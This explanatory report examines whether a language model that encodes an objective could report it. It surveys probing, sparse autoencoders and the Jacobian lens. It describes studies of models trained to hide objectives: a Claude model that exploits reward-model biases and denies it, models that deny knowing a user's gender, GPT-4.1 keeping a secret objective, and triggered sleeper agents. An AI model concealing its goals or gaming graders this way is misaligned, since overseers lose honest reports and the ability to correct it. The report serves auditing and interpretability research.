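# Does an internally represented objective imply that a language model could report it?

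## What does it mean for a model to encode an objective and to be able to report it?

A large language model produces text one piece at a time, and before each piece it computes many numbers that its users never see. Interpretability researchers study these numbers and can often tell which topics, facts and plans they represent. Sometimes researchers find a goal that the model leaves out of its answers or denies. The model may have been able to name the goal and withheld it, but the finding alone does not establish that.

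Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, deliberately built such a case. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to seek high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that score a chatbot's answers during training, and never to admit it. The model adds chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong because it has learned that the graders give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. When asked why, it answers vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) later examined a readout of this model's internal representations as it began a reply. The words "reward" and "bias" ranked near the top, even on prompts unrelated to the objective, such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never appeared in the readout of a comparison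 model that lacked the objective.

An objective, in this sense, is an outcome or standard that a model's behaviour serves across many situations, which makes it more than a habit. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors that graders might make and trained a model to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the others, which had only the graders' supposed approval in common with the 47. A habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would not have spread to other errors.

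### From text to numbers and back

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen3-32B, an open model that comes up again below, has 64. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier token positions, and other components transform what is already at the current position. Neither kind overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, so that for layer $\ell$ and token position $t$

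$$h_{\ell+1,t} = h_{\ell,t} + f_\ell(h_{\ell,1},\dots,h_{\ell,t}),$$

where $f_\ell$ stands for everything the layer computes. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. Activations change with every text. The weights, the numbers that fix what each $f_\ell$ does, stay the same once training ends.

After the last layer the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a fixed unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

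$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{\text{final},t})\big).$$

The model writes "I have no hidden goals" one token at a time, appending each token to the text before drawing the next.

Everything a model says about itself comes out of that last step. For a fact encoded at layer 40 to reach an answer, later layers at the same position, or attention heads at later positions, have to use it to make particular words more likely at the right moment. A researcher can read layer 40 directly, without relying on this later processing. Most of the difficulty in answering the title question comes from that difference.

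### Four claims about a piece of content

People who say that a model "has" an objective inside it may be making any of four claims, and each claim after the first requires more evidence than the one before it.

1. The objective is decodable: an outside classifier can recover it from activations. Researchers call such a classifier a probe.
2. The objective is causally used: changing its representation changes what the model does, in the way the supposed content predicts.
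3. The objective is available to report: the model's own unchanged computations can put it into words when a question calls for it.
4. The model reports the objective.

A probe may decode information that no later part of the network uses. A model may also use a representation for some tasks but not others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of the word "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been decodable from the activations in all three tasks, and the pattern held across eight passages. The model must have used some other representation of the language to write the continuation.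 So a claim that a model uses a represented goal is incomplete unless it specifies which behaviour the model uses the goal for.

A model can use information for some tasks without that information being available for others. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, give an example that doesn't involve goals. They had Qwen3-32B read descriptions of eight characters, each with one trait. While the model reads about one character, its activations also carry the previous character's trait, in a separate format called the prior-entity slot. The model uses this slot to say who came after Alice in a list and to notice that two neighbouring characters have opposite traits. But it does not use the slot to answer whether anyone in the story is tall, even though a probe can read the answer there.

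The model still gets the question right, because it retrieves the same fact from the tokens that originally described the tall character. Even when a model can't use one copy of the information in its answer, it can usually use another. Models can fail when a sentence forces two facts onto a single token, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". Open-weight models scored near chance on questions about such sentences, while the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could parse them. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the restricted slot explains the failures, which is plausible but unproven.

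Information that a model uses silently can still be available for it to report. Gurnee and colleagues also had a model continue text with lines of a fixed width. The model broke its lines at about the right column, so it was tracking their length, but no number showed up in the J-space, the part of the activations that they tie to verbal report. When they then asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the J-space and the model answered correctly. A reading taken while a model is doing another task therefore cannot settle whether the model could state the content if asked.

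The easiest gap to demonstrate is when a model has information available but doesn't report it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on a fact while denying that they know it. One model gives advice suited to a female user but, when asked directly, says it has no information about the user's gender. Internal readings can show strong signals of "female" during the denial. When the researchers write the opening words of a reply and let the model finish it, the model often reveals the fact, with no change to its weights.

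A model's true statement about its goals does not show that the model can report the representation a researcher found. The model might have guessed, or inferred its goals from its earlier answers in the conversation. To show that the representation is available to report, the statement has to depend on it, so that changing the representation changes the statement.

### What "a represented objective" can refer to

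A model that summarises *Macbeth* has to encode Macbeth's ambition to be king, but no one would attribute that ambition to the model. Any system that can read about goals will represent text about goals, so a probe trained to detect "pursuit of power" may be detecting the topic rather than an objective of the model.

Auditors want to find a goal that the model represents as its own, or more exactly as the goal of the Assistant, the character that training teaches the model to speak as. This is hard to distinguish from a representation of someone else's goal, because the model may use the same internal representations for both. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. Gurnee and colleagues summarise one of the paper's results as showing that the same directions in activation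 space encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a third person in a story or the Assistant. If goals work the same way, a researcher who finds the direction for a goal learns which goal is represented but not whose it is.

The readout in the opening case has this weakness. It lists "reward" and "bias" next to words such as "ai" and "assistant", but the method returns words without grammar, so the reader has to supply any sentence that links them, such as "this assistant wants reward". Gurnee and colleagues concede that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model binds the three together. The comparison model reads the same prompts and shows neither "reward" nor "bias", so the prompts cannot be the source. Even so, a model that has merely learned a lot about reward models might show the same two words.

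There is also a kind of goal that no activation represents. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, discusses philosopher Daniel Dennett's anecdote about a programmer who says of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark predicts the program's play very well, yet nothing inside the program amounts to that thought. Cummins explains that this could happen if the program considers its weaker pieces first, turns to the queen only when no other move scores well enough, and scores moves in a way that rewards aggression, which is scarce in the opening. The queen would then regularly come out early, even though the program never represents early queen play as a goal.

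Cummins distinguishes representing a rule from executing it. A rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, then stretch" but represents nothing. Similarly, a language model's weights might produce behaviour that looks organised around an outcome without computing a vector that represents the outcome. A probe could still do well on such a model by detecting the circumstances that trigger the behaviour. The model might even describe the tendency correctly from evidence of its own behaviour. But it would have no represented objective to read out, so this report's title question would not apply to it.

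### What "could report" can mean

The test that requires the least of the researcher and the most of the model is whether the model states its objective when asked. The secret-keeping models show that a model can encode information and still fail this test.

On a more generous reading, a model can report an objective if some prompt gets it to state the objective without changing its weights. Cywiński and colleagues' completed replies count under this reading. So do some replies from the reward-pleasing model that Anthropic's auditors tested. The auditors began the model's reply with a mock private note about what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued the note by saying that it was taking care to avoid mentioning reward models. The prompt must not contain the answer, and the result has to beat guessing, which is right half the time for a two-way fact such as gender.

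We could also count a model as able to report an objective if it does so after further training that teaches it to be honest but not what the objective is. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the assistant answers a school-level question, rightly or wrongly, and then says truthfully whether the answer was right. None of the exchanges mentioned goals. They then gave the model a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights regardless of price, told it to keep the objective confidential, and questioned it after the task. Before the training, the model always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards, its answers distinguished runs with a secret objective from runs without one almost perfectly. The F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0 to 0.98. Under further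 questioning, the model revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. A major limitation is that the objective was written in the model's instructions, where attention could look it up, so the result may not extend to objectives that training has encoded in the weights.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of variants of one model, each with a known peculiarity, then trained a single set of add-on weights to make every variant describe its own. They attached these weights to a rebuilt version of the reward-pleasing model, which they had not used to train the add-on. Across 100 questions, the model reported 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the add-on, but it never reported the objective of scoring well with reward models. The model may not have encoded that objective in a form it could report,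 or the add-on, trained on one behaviour per model, may have learned to describe only behaviours.

Training a model to be candid changes its weights, which may create a connection between an encoded objective and the model's reports. If the trained model then reports the objective correctly, this shows that the objective was encoded, but not that the original model could have reported it.

On the most permissive reading of "able to report", a model can report an objective if it can be trained to state it, even when the training data contains the statement. A model fine-tuned on the sentence "I aim to please reward models" will produce that sentence whatever it encodes, so on this reading almost any model could report almost anything.

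The answer to the title question depends on what "could report" means. It is no if the model must state its objective when asked directly, and trivially yes if the model can first be trained on the answer. The real disagreement is about prompting and training the model to be candid. Here, unless qualified, "could report" means that some prompt that does not reveal the objective would get the model to state it, without any change to its weights. This definition keeps the model under discussion fixed and does not count a refusal as an inability. Its drawback is that failed prompts, however many, cannot show that a model is unable to report its objective, although one successful prompt can show that it is able to.

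### Why a model might deny what a reading shows

When a researcher finds an objective in a model's activations and the model denies having it, the researcher may have misread the activations. We can call this a misread representation, because the activations carry something other than what the researcher's label claims. Anthropic's auditors came close to this error. One team gave the reward-pleasing model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which sparse-autoencoder features were active. These features are directions in activation space that a second network finds and that people or models then label. Some of the active features were about reward-model bias, which at first looked like knowledge the model was withholding. The researchers then used the same sentence in an ordinary search for training documents with a similar meaning, which found the incriminating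 documents just as well. The features may have been responding to the subject of the sentence.

Another test gave more support to this interpretation. While the model wrote a recipe that included chocolate where it didn't belong, features labeled as reward-model bias were active alongside cooking features. A document search based on the recipe would have found only more recipes. Switching the bias features on and off controlled whether the model added the chocolate. This gives some reason to trust the label, and two explanations of the model's denial remain.

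A model can fail to report content it encodes for two reasons. It may lack access, meaning that it encodes the content and may act on it but cannot use it in a verbal answer, as with the prior-entity slot. Or it may conceal the content, by denying or omitting something it has available to report. Concealment doesn't require an intention to deceive, so it includes a stock denial learned in training. The reward-pleasing model's history suggests concealment, because it readily said that it wanted high scores before Anthropic's researchers trained it to keep quiet. That training could in principle have removed the model's ability to report the objective rather than taught it to withhold it, but the slips in the mock private note are evidence against this.

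## What does a probe or a sparse-autoencoder feature show?

Claims that a model has a goal it doesn't mention usually rest on a probe or on the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Either one alone shows only that the content can be decoded from the model's activations.

### How researchers train and score a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether layer 40 of a model encodes the language of a text. They run the model on a few thousand Spanish and French passages, save the activation $h$ at the last token of each, and attach the correct label. A linear probe then computes

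$$p(\text{Spanish}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+c),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts the vector $w$ and the number $c$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then score the probe on passages they left out of its training.

The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along it each activation lies. A simpler way to get $w$ is to subtract the average activation on French passages from the average on Spanish ones.

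A good score does prove something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains what in terms of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label $Z$:

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h).$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before observing the activation, and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss cannot fall below $H(Z\mid h)$, so an expected loss below $H(Z)$ guarantees that the activations carry information about the label. A high loss doesn't show that the information is absent, because a better probe might find it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, points out that the score also depends on the type of probe and the dataset the researchers choose, as well as on the model.

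None of this involves the layers after layer 40, which are the ones that produce the model's answer.

### A model with two numbers

Suppose a model's whole internal state is two independent numbers, $h=(a,b)$, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The model answers every question from $a$ alone, with "yes" if $a=+1$ and "no" if $a=-1$. Researchers train a linear probe to predict $b$. Training gives $w=(0,1)$, so $w\cdot h=b$ and the probe is always correct.

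The model's answer depends on a different direction, $u=(1,0)$. If the researchers change $b$ from $+1$ to $-1$, the probe's output flips but the model's answer stays the same. Moving the state a distance $\delta$ along $w$ changes the score that determines the answer by $\delta(u\cdot w)$, which is zero here. The probe's training fitted $w$ to labels and did not use $u$.

Now suppose that $a$ and $b$ always match in the researchers' examples. The difference between the two averages is then $(2,2)$, a direction that mixes both numbers. This probe is also perfect, and subtracting its direction from the state $(1,1)$ flips the answer, but only because it changes $a$. Intervening along a probe's direction changes everything that direction mixes together, so researchers who thought they had found $b$ would wrongly conclude that the answer depends on it.

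We can extend the example to reporting by making the model's action depend on $b$ while its spoken answer still depends on $a$. Changing $b$ then changes the action but not the answer. The content is decodable and causally used, but it is unavailable to the spoken answer.

Real models carry a lot of information that their current answer doesn't need. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three models that accept images gave one-word answers to questions such as whether a picture contained a blue sphere. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered nearly everything about the scene, including the colours and number of background objects that no question mentioned. The final scores for "Yes" and "No" mainly carried information that could alter the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture. A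 probe with access to thousands of numbers can therefore recover more than the model's answer contains, even when the model isn't hiding anything.

### Controls on the probe

A powerful probe may also learn part of the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word had a random label that was fixed across contexts. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to encode these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

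A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two tasks selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The linear probe's result is therefore much stronger evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech, even though both probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels.

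However, a control task guards against only one shortcut, memorisation, and a probe might exploit another. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but keeps a single label in the control task, so the best way to solve the control task is to memorise each word's label.

Newer controls target the shortcut available in a particular dataset. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state out of a model's written reasoning will succeed. Copying earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled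 control on AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

Generalisation can also serve as a control. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), which covers 25 models, requires a probe for grammaticality to work on kinds of error left out of its training and not to respond to other properties that correlate with grammaticality. Similarly, a probe for reward-seeking should work on exploits absent from its training data and stay inactive on a news article about reward models.

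### Removing the information

Better controls make it more credible that the content is there, but researchers have to intervene on the model's activations to find out whether the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe for a grammatical property of words in BERT, another early language model, and deleted the direction it found from BERT's activations. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions, since any damage to an activation might hurt performance.

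| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could find where phrases begin, but BERT predicted words just as well after that information was removed. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing a property hurt BERT's predictions. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found something similar using tasks in which a property could not help the model. Probes still recovered the property, even when it was distributed as random noise.

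These are old results on small models, and even for BERT, the conclusion that it doesn't use phrase boundaries needs qualifying. The figures above come from runs in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, as BERT's training does, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than the random control did. They also intervened on the final layer, and suggest that BERT may have finished using the information by then. Similarly, if deleting a suspected goal from a late layer leaves behaviour unchanged, the model may already have used the goal in earlier layers.

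Removing a property can also destroy much else that the model uses. Eliminating information about the grammatical links between words required deleting 738 directions. Prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions instead still lowered it to 12.3%.

Researchers now often add a direction instead of deleting one, which is called steering. If adding a "refusal" direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, the direction affects refusal. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept this as evidence of causal influence but warn that a steering vector may alter several features at once or work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The version of the two-number model in which $a$ and $b$ always match has this problem.

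### When a decodable pattern counts as a representation

Harding combines these experiments into three conditions for representation. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

A successful probe shows that the information condition is met. The use condition is harder to test, because nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, and any one probe is only a proxy for them. Harding therefore asks for an intervention that reduces the information available to every plausible probe while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged. If the model then does worse at the task, it was using the information.

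The misrepresentation condition is meant to explain a model's errors. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and someone suggests it took "waltzes" for a verb. On Harding's account, this means the activation led the later layers to process the word as if it were a verb. If the explanation is right, changing the activation to encode a noun should correct the judgment.

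Philosophers disagree about this last condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. But tying it to a task is useful for a question about reporting, because a model may use the same activations to act on a goal but not to answer a question about it. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several sciences, argues that information a hypothetical decoder, such as a probe, could read may not count as a representation if the rest of the system never receives it.

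Harding's conditions are hard to apply to an objective because they concern properties of the input. Encoding "waltzes" as a verb is a mistake when the word is a noun. An objective doesn't describe the input, so it is less clear what would make it incorrect. A model can be wrong about what its instructions ask for or what graders reward, but those are errors about the world, and it can make them whether or not it wants to follow the instructions or please the graders.

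### Where SAE features get their names

Probes can find only what researchers think to look for, which is a serious limitation when the goal is unknown. An SAE avoids it. The SAE is a second network that turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard version, training minimises

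$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i,$$

so the SAE must reconstruct the activation accurately while using few active entries. Each entry of $f$ has its own column in $W_d$, and that column is the feature's direction.

Nothing in this formula rewards features that people can understand. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the meaning comes from a separate step. A person or a model reads the texts where a feature is most active, writes down what they have in common, and tests this label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. OpenAI researchers who automated this step for GPT-2's neurons acknowledged that the test cannot distinguish what a feature does from something that correlates with it.

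Suppose a feature is active whenever an assistant flatters its grader. The labels "wants to please the grader" and "text about grading" would both predict its activity on similar transcripts. Testing the feature on a magazine article about school exams could show which label fits better, but only if someone thought to include one. The newer tools that Šekrst and Geld mainly discuss, which describe an activation in full English sentences, have the same weakness.

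Researchers can test a feature without relying on its label by intervening on it. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The features came from a tool, related to the SAE, that imitates the model's computations, but the model itself produced the new answer.

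Even a successful intervention does not fully settle what a feature encodes. Discussing a different experiment, on a model's guesses about what would earn reward, Šekrst and Geld note that a belief, a representation of the instructions and a disposition towards a certain output would all respond to steering in the same direction. If turning a feature up makes the model seek reward, the feature could therefore encode any of the three.

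### A goal that never varies

Probes distinguish between cases, such as passages in different languages, but a goal that training has fixed in the weights is the same on every input. If researchers label all of a model's activations "wants high reward scores", the label $Z$ has zero entropy, $H(Z)=0$, so its mutual information with the activations is zero whatever they contain. A probe that always outputs "yes" would score 100%. Harding makes the related point that a single activation vector, taken alone, carries no mutual information because it is a constant.

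An SAE trained on that model alone can miss the goal in a similar way. If the goal adds the same vector to every activation, the SAE can store that vector in the constant term $b_d$ without using a feature to represent it.

Researchers can create variation in the goal by comparing models, for instance a checkpoint from before the goal was trained in with one from after. But further training also changes many other things. With only two models, any other change, such as a new writing style or better knowledge of reward models, coincides exactly with the goal, and more texts can't separate them. A comparison model trained on the same material without the goal would help, as would many models with different goals, like the hundreds of variants that Shenoy and colleagues trained.

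Barez and colleagues describe ways of making such comparisons with SAEs, which they call model diffing. In one, researchers train an SAE on the original model, then continue training it in stages, introducing the new data and the new model separately before combining them. Features that appear only in the combined stage probably come from the model's additional training. But that training can also rotate the direction of a feature the model already had, and current methods may count it as new. Barez and colleagues advise treating features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses. The later model may not use a feature found only there, and the feature's content may already have been present in the earlier model.

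The other option is to study one model and look for content that appears only when the goal bears on the input. For example, the reward-pleasing model's bias features were active as it added chocolate to a recipe. Another example comes from sleeper agents, models that researchers train to misbehave only when the prompt contains a trigger such as the year 2024. Barez and colleagues report that a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues used a probe to detect the triggered state with an AUROC above 99%. The probe's direction came from prompts unrelated to the trigger, which asked whether the AI was doing something dangerous and gave the answer "yes" in some cases and "no" in others.

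MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the probe works because triggered and ordinary activations lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. The probe is good enough to serve as an alarm, but it is much weaker evidence about the model's objectives, because it may be detecting only the trigger and not a representation of the model's own behaviour as dangerous.

### Probing an agent with a known goal

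In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids containing walls. The prompt showed the full grid as text and told the model to get from its position, A, to the goal square, G, in as few steps as possible, so the goal was known before any probing.

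Arghal and colleagues first tested the model's behaviour. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and goal made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the path, the model always fetched the key first and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. They conjecture that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the instruction.

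Arghal and colleagues then trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. Each probe took an activation and a square's coordinates and predicted what was in the square. On 11 × 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer was right 75.7% of the time and a linear probe 39.1%. They infer that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, but the design of the linear probe may explain the gap. Its score for "goal" is the sum of one term computed from the activation and another computed from the coordinates, so a change in the activation shifts that score by the same amount for every square. Identifying the goal square requires comparing each square's coordinates with the goal's location, which such a sum does badly even if the activation encodes that location linearly.

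The probe's map also made it possible to test whether moves that look like mistakes on the real grid are sensible on the grid as the model represents it. On average, 57.9% of the model's suboptimal moves were optimal on the decoded map. This is suggestive, but between 61% and 87% of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, depending on grid size, were right on the real one. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having reduced a blurred map to a single location each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate locations, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, although extra candidates also give a move more ways to count as optimal.

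They could also decode upcoming moves. Before the model reasoned, their best decoder correctly predicted its next move 41.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. After it reasoned, the figure was 66.5%, while the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%.

The interventions were less encouraging. Arghal and colleagues took activations from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place and substituted them into the original run. Substituting them at one layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the layers and tokens where the probes had worked. Substituting them at every layer always changed it, but that comes close to giving the model a different grid. They say they have not established a causal link between the representations they decoded and the model's behaviour.

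Their probes recovered the location of the goal square, the distance to it and part of a plan for reaching it, all of which differ from grid to grid. The goal itself was the same in every run, so no probe could have learned to detect it. Researchers could vary the goal by keeping the grid fixed and telling the model in some runs to reach the key or to stay away from G. Changing the instruction would not vary a goal that training has fixed in the weights.

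## How does encoded information reach the model's words?

To find out whether a model could report what a probe found, researchers have to trace that information through the layers after the one the probe reads.

### From "Jordan" to "basketball"

Language models complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains how they do this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Anthropic invited this set of responses to the work of Gurnee and colleagues.

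At the token "Jordan", the model combines the current token with the previous one, "Michael". Components called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) then use the full name to retrieve stored information about the man and add it to the residual stream at that position. This information includes "basketball", but also "Chicago" and much else. The model does not need the sport yet, because the next word is "plays".

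The sport then has to get to the last token, "of", where the model chooses its next word. Attention heads carry it there. Leaving out some rescaling, a head in layer $\ell$ adds this to the residual stream at position $t'$:

$$\sum_{t\le t'} a_{t',t}\,W_{OV}\,h_{\ell,t}.$$

The weights $a_{t',t}$ add up to 1 and determine how much the head takes from each position. The fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ determines which parts of the vector at that position the head copies, and in what form. Here, a large weight on "Jordan" and a suitable $W_{OV}$ let the head copy the sport but not "Chicago". Later layers transform the result until the row of $W_U$ for "basketball" gives the highest score.

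"Chicago" never reaches the output in this sentence, but a question about Jordan's city would have retrieved it.

Information can also fail to reach the output even when a question requires it. It may be encoded in a direction that $W_{OV}$ shrinks to nearly zero or that later layers don't use. This seems to happen to the traits in Bogdan and Lindsey's prior-entity slot.

The information may also fail to reach later positions if every attention head that could copy it gives its position a weight near zero. A later question cannot change the earlier activations, because information in these models flows only forward through the text. For example, asking a model why it put chocolate in a recipe does not change its activations from when it wrote "chocolate". The question can only affect what later positions retrieve from those activations or newly compute.

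The information may also appear at too late a layer. An attention head in layer 40 can use only what earlier layers have computed. If a 64-layer model first computes a fact in layer 62, few layers remain to carry it to another position and turn it into a word. The model can get around this by writing the fact down, since every token it writes becomes input to the first layer.

### The Jacobian lens

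Tracing each of these routes separately would be slow, and they differ from one sentence to the next. The Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures the routes' combined effect.

Suppose we add a small vector $\delta$ to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$. The change passes through the remaining layers and, through attention, to later positions. As long as $\delta$ is small, the final vector at position $t'$ changes by approximately

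$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'}\approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta .$$

The matrix of derivatives is the Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit change in one number of the activation. Multiplying the Jacobian by $W_U$ gives the corresponding changes in every word's score, apart from the final rescaling.

In the two-number model described earlier, the Jacobian maps the direction $(0,1)$ to zero, so this method would not detect $b$, although a probe can recover it perfectly.

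A Jacobian from a single text mixes two things. It reflects the model's general tendency to say a concept's name when the concept is active, and also the particular use the model is making of the concept in that text. If the text asks for the capital of France, strengthening "France" raises the score of "Paris". If it asks about the language, the same change raises "French". Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over positions and over 1,000 texts similar to those used in pretraining:

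$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The particular uses vary from text to text and largely average out, while the tendency to say "France" remains. To read an activation, they replace all the later layers with this one matrix:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

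The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Each word $w$ has its own lens vector $v_w$, the corresponding row of $W_UJ_\ell$, and the word's score depends mainly on $v_w\cdot h_\ell$.

Including later positions in the average also matters. "Basketball" is very unlikely to come immediately after "Jordan" but quite likely to come up soon. Nanda points out that versions of the lens that count only the next token do only slightly better than the logit lens, an older method that applies $W_U$ directly to the middle layers.

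However, the averaging can hide content that the model could report. Suppose some direction strongly raises the score of the word "reward" when a user asks the model about its training, and does nothing otherwise. If one text in 1,000 contains such a question, the average effect is a thousandth of the effect in that text, and the lens will barely detect it. The model could still report the content whenever someone asked. A word's absence from the lens's output is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks access to the concept.

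### What counts as J-space

The vocabulary contains more words than an activation has numbers, so combinations of the lens vectors can generally reproduce any activation. If every combination counted, the J-space would contain everything the model encodes. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sparse combinations, which are sums of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. An activation's J-space component is the closest such combination to it, and the remainder is its non-J-space component.

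The limit is set at 25 because, beyond about that number, adding another lens vector typically improves the reconstruction no more than adding a random direction would. But Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the exact limit is somewhat arbitrary, and changing it changes which content counts as part of the J-space component. At the limits they use, this component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

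The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put the two together. An objective such as "score well with reward models" would appear as separate tokens at best. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to extend the method to phrases, but expect those extensions can be improved.

How a model's vocabulary divides up language also affects what the lens can show. The Chinese model Qwen has single tokens for phrases such as "what does this mean". When Nanda and two colleagues applied the lens to Qwen, these tokens ranked highly at the ends of ambiguous sentences. Nanda suspects that English-language models represent something similar, which the lens misses because they have no single token for it.

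Depth is another restriction. The lens returns mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it returns the word the model is about to write. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to detect such content.

In one experiment that didn't rely on the lens, researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about the layer where the lens becomes readable, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The representation therefore does change at about that depth, but this doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing the model could report.

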